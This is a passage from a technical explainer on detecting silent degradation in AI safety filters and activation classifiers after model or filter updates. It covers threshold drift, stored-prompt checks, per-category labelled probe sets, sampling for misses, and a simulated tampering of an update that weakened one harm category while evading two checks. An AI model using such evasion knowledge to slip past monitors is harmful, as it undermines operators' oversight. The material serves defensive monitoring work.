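The usual measure of a detector's quality, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't change either. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The example has 50 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, and the harmful one scores higher in 49 of them, so the AUROC is 0.98. The update subtracts 0.20 from every score, which leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.98. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which is now too high. Lowering it to 0.30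 would restore all nine blocks.

### Model updates and activation classifiers

Activation classifiers are especially exposed to this problem because they read a model's internal states, which change when developers replace the model, even if nobody touches the classifier or its threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on 16 updates of public models. They trained each classifier on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran it unchanged on the new model. They counted a case as damaged if the share of harmless prompts it flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half.

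Two of the updates ran on a second set of prompts, which makes 18 cases. In the first phase, the update damaged the filter in eight of nine cases, each time by making it flag too much. In the worst case, replacing the original Mistral-7B with its instruction-trained version raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. A canary probe would probably have passed here too, because detection of harmful prompts rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, and a benign control chosen for its very low score is unlikely to be among the 15% of harmless prompts flagged.

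In the second phase, the filter flagged too much in two of nine cases and let more through in one. In that last case, a newer version of the instruction-trained Mistral model replaced an older one. Detection fell by about half, from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the filter ranked prompts almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.973 compared with 0.978.

An operator can't estimate from one case how often updates weaken a filter in this way. The difference between the phases is also hard to interpret, because the first mostly compared original models with their instruction-trained versions and fed both the bare prompt, while the second mostly compared instruction-trained models in their normal chat format. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters. Even so, damage in 11 of 18 cases is a good reason to test an activation classifier after every model update.

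### Checking the threshold with stored harmless prompts

Shire and Kim tested a check that needs only the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. The operator runs them through the new model, takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates the flag rate as the share of a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation that lies above the threshold. Suppose the old scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1%. If the new scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the threshold is only 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated rate is about 6.4%. The check raises an alarm when the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved.

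Shire and Kim scored this check on 156 cases from the first phase, with classifiers that read different layers of the models. It flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the others. They compared it with a rule based on AUROC criteria that Duan (2026) proposed in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. That rule raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70, and it flagged 1.9% of the damaged cases.

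Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the bell curve, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the undamaged ones. The count is probably the better starting point for most operators because it is easier to explain. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of the damaged cases, but it also flagged almost half of the undamaged ones.

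If the rate has moved, the operator can choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the same prompts on the new model. In the first phase, this returned the rate to within a few percent of its target in every case. It doesn't necessarily restore detection, which in the worst Mistral case ended at 35.1%, below the 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection, because anyone who can alter them can influence the new threshold.

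### Losses in a single category

Harmless prompts can't show that a filter has stopped recognising one kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated someone who tampers with a model update to weaken detection in a chosen category. They tried a weaker and a stronger form of tampering on three categories. In one category, the stronger form lowered detection by at least ten percentage points in three of five runs without triggering either the bell-curve check or the AUROC rule.

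They then tried a canary made of labelled harmful prompts, with 99, 71 and 47 for the three categories. The canary compares each category's detection rate before and after the update and raises an alarm if the largest fall exceeds a limit. Across all three categories, nine runs with the stronger form of tampering lowered the chosen category's detection rate by at least ten points at the existing threshold. The canary flagged all nine, including those that both other checks missed.

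Shire and Kim added this canary after they had seen the results of the tampering, and nobody tried to evade it. It raised no false alarms in 603 draws from untampered updates, but this was guaranteed because they set the limit just above the highest value in those same draws. A new harmless update could still exceed the limit. The canary's estimate of the loss was rough, falling within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure in only five of the nine runs. Its results are still a strong reason to test each category separately.

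An operator can avoid the problem with the limit by setting it on one group of healthy runs and counting false alarms on another. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which tests a drift alarm for safety classifiers, did this with 60 runs that were not used to choose the settings. Ten produced a false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8.3% to 28.5%.

### A labelled set for each category

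A single known-bad request shows only whether the filter blocked that request. The operator can use a fixed set of labelled requests for each category to measure a detection rate and see when it falls.

The set should resemble the harmful requests that the filter is meant to catch, including some that it only just blocks and some that it misses. In the opening example, a set made only of the four requests that score above 0.75 would have shown a 100% block rate both before and after the update, because all four stay above the threshold.

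The size of the set depends on the smallest loss that the operator wants to notice. Let n be the number of requests in the set that a healthy filter blocks, and f the share of such requests that the filter has since lost. If the set is a fair sample, each of the n requests is now a miss with probability f. One miss might be a fluke, so suppose the alarm needs three. The chance of getting too few is

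```
P(0, 1 or 2 misses) = (1 − f)^n + n f (1 − f)^(n−1) + n(n − 1)/2 × f² (1 − f)^(n−2)
```

The operator needs the smallest n that brings this below 5%.

| Share of blocked requests that the filter has lost | Blocked requests needed in the set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 5% | 124 |

To notice a loss of 10%, the operator needs 61 requests that the healthy filter blocks. If the filter normally catches 87% of harmful requests in this category, the operator needs a set of 70 to get those 61. Ten categories need 700 requests. Running them all once a day uses about half as many requests as a canary probe that runs every minute, so an operator can easily run both. The full set should also run after every update to the filter or the model.

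A set of 70 probes gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the filter blocks 61 of them, the measured rate is 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 93% for the true rate in the category. If it blocks only 52 after an update, the measured rate falls to 74%, with an interval of 63% to 83%. The intervals overlap, so someone who compared only the intervals might conclude that the filter had not weakened.

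But the requests are the same as before, so the operator can compare the results one by one. Nine requests that the filter used to block now get through, and none has changed in the other direction. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all nine would go the same way about once in 256 times. The filter has almost certainly become weaker, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

Each category of request needs its own result, because an average can hide a category that the filter barely covers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Uber that keeps AI agents to their intended jobs. One tested version, which used only a list of forbidden intents, caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job, such as a banking question put to a travel assistant. That version would have blocked a canary probe with a blatant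 attack almost every time, so the probe would not have revealed the gap.

The operator also has to keep the set away from whoever tunes the filter, or the filter may improve only on those 70 requests. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompt a change separate from those that test it, and they group variants of the same attack so that near-copies don't end up in both.

Detecting slow losses requires comparing results over a longer period. If the filter stops blocking one more request each month, no day looks much worse than the day before. *MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems, compares the average of the last 7 days with that of the last 30 to catch slow declines. But a 30-day average eventually falls along with the filter's performance, so it is safer to keep the results from launch as a permanent reference.

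### Intermittent failures

A labelled set can also detect a filter that fails only some of the time. On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare reported such a problem in AI Security for Apps, a product that checks prompts before they reach customers' AI applications. According to Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), the company began investigating "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" at 16:31 UTC and was working on a fix three minutes later. Cloudflare did not say in either update what caused the failures, how many prompts they affected, or whether any harmful prompts got through.

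Suppose a filter's detector fails at random on 10% of requests and the filter lets those through. With one canary probe a minute, three misses in a row would take an average of 1,110 probes, or about 18 hours. A single run of a set with 61 requests that the filter normally blocks has a 95% chance of producing at least three misses.

Running the probe set again helps identify the fault. If the filter has weakened, it will mostly miss the same requests the second time. If the failures are intermittent, it will miss different ones, spread across all the categories.

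The expected answer for each request should include its category. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* explains that the detector only fills in two fields, one for whether the prompt is unsafe and one for its categories, and that customers write the rules that act on them. A sample rule in Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* matches only prompts about non-violent crime or hate. If an update made the detector file a fraud prompt under some other category, it would still mark the prompt as unsafe, but this rule would no longer match it.

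### Why block rates are not error rates

The block rate is easy to collect, and a sudden change in it is worth investigating. But it combines correct blocks with wrong ones and depends on how many harmful requests arrive. For example, if a filter receives a million requests a day, 0.5% of them harmful, and blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others, it makes 4,500 correct blocks and 9,950 wrong ones.

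| What has changed | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| The filter now catches 45% of harmful requests | 2,250 | 9,950 | 12,200 |
| Half as many harmful requests arrive | 2,250 | 9,975 | 12,225 |
| The filter catches 45% and wrongly blocks 1.23% of the rest | 2,250 | 12,239 | 14,489 |

The second and third rows are nearly the same, although the filter is broken in one and healthy in the other. In the last row, the filter detects half as much as before, but the total has barely changed.

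Pal and colleagues therefore use block rates only to find examples worth investigating. They say that estimating how often a filter is wrong requires examples with known labels or independently judged samples. Other signals that don't use labels have the same limitation. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitor for toxicity filters, tracks changes in vocabulary, the model's confidence and a "false-negative-risk" score, which the paper distinguishes from the actual share of toxic content missed.

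### A second filter and later review

Running a second filter on the same traffic shows where the two disagree. Pal and colleagues do this before a new policy goes live by running it on sampled traffic without enforcing its decisions. Disagreements help reviewers find mistakes, but they don't show which filter is wrong, and a harmful request that both filters miss produces no disagreement. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two filters based on language models both missed 5.2% of harmful actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A rule-based filter and a language model shared far fewer misses. The second filter should therefore work differently from the first, and reviewers should also read some requests on which the two agree.

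Only a review of allowed traffic can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to put in a test set. But misses are rare. In the example above, a healthy filter allows roughly 985,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful, or about one in 2,000. Reviewers who picked requests at random would have to read about 60,000 to find 30 misses.

They can save effort by reading more of the requests that scored just below the threshold and giving each miss they find more weight the less likely it was to be sampled. *PinSieve* (2026), a system that sorts content by quality, estimates its miss rate this way. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling separately from high-scoring and low-scoring items cut the spread of the estimated detection rate from 0.034 to 0.014.

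The estimated detection rate can still depend on very few harmful requests. Suppose 5,000 allowed requests scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read one in ten of them and find 30 harmful ones, which stand for 300. They read one in a thousand of the other 980,000 and find one harmful request, which stands for 1,000. With 4,500 correct blocks, the estimated detection rate is 78%. If they had missed that one request, the estimate would have been 94%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem with a scanner for rule violations. Reviewers sampled flagged and unflagged cases separately, struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations, and could estimate the scanner's detection rate only within wide ranges.

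User reports can set an upper limit on a filter's detection rate without any sampling. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that confirmed reports of harmful content give a minimum number of misses, however few people report. If a filter correctly blocked 2,700 items and reviewers confirmed 300 reported misses, its detection rate was at most 90%. An absence of reports doesn't show that the filter is working, since users seldom report misses.

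Misses confirmed by reviewers are good candidates for the labelled set, but adding them lowers the measured detection rate even if the filter hasn't changed. The operator should run the same version of the filter on the old and new sets, then start a new series with the new set's result.
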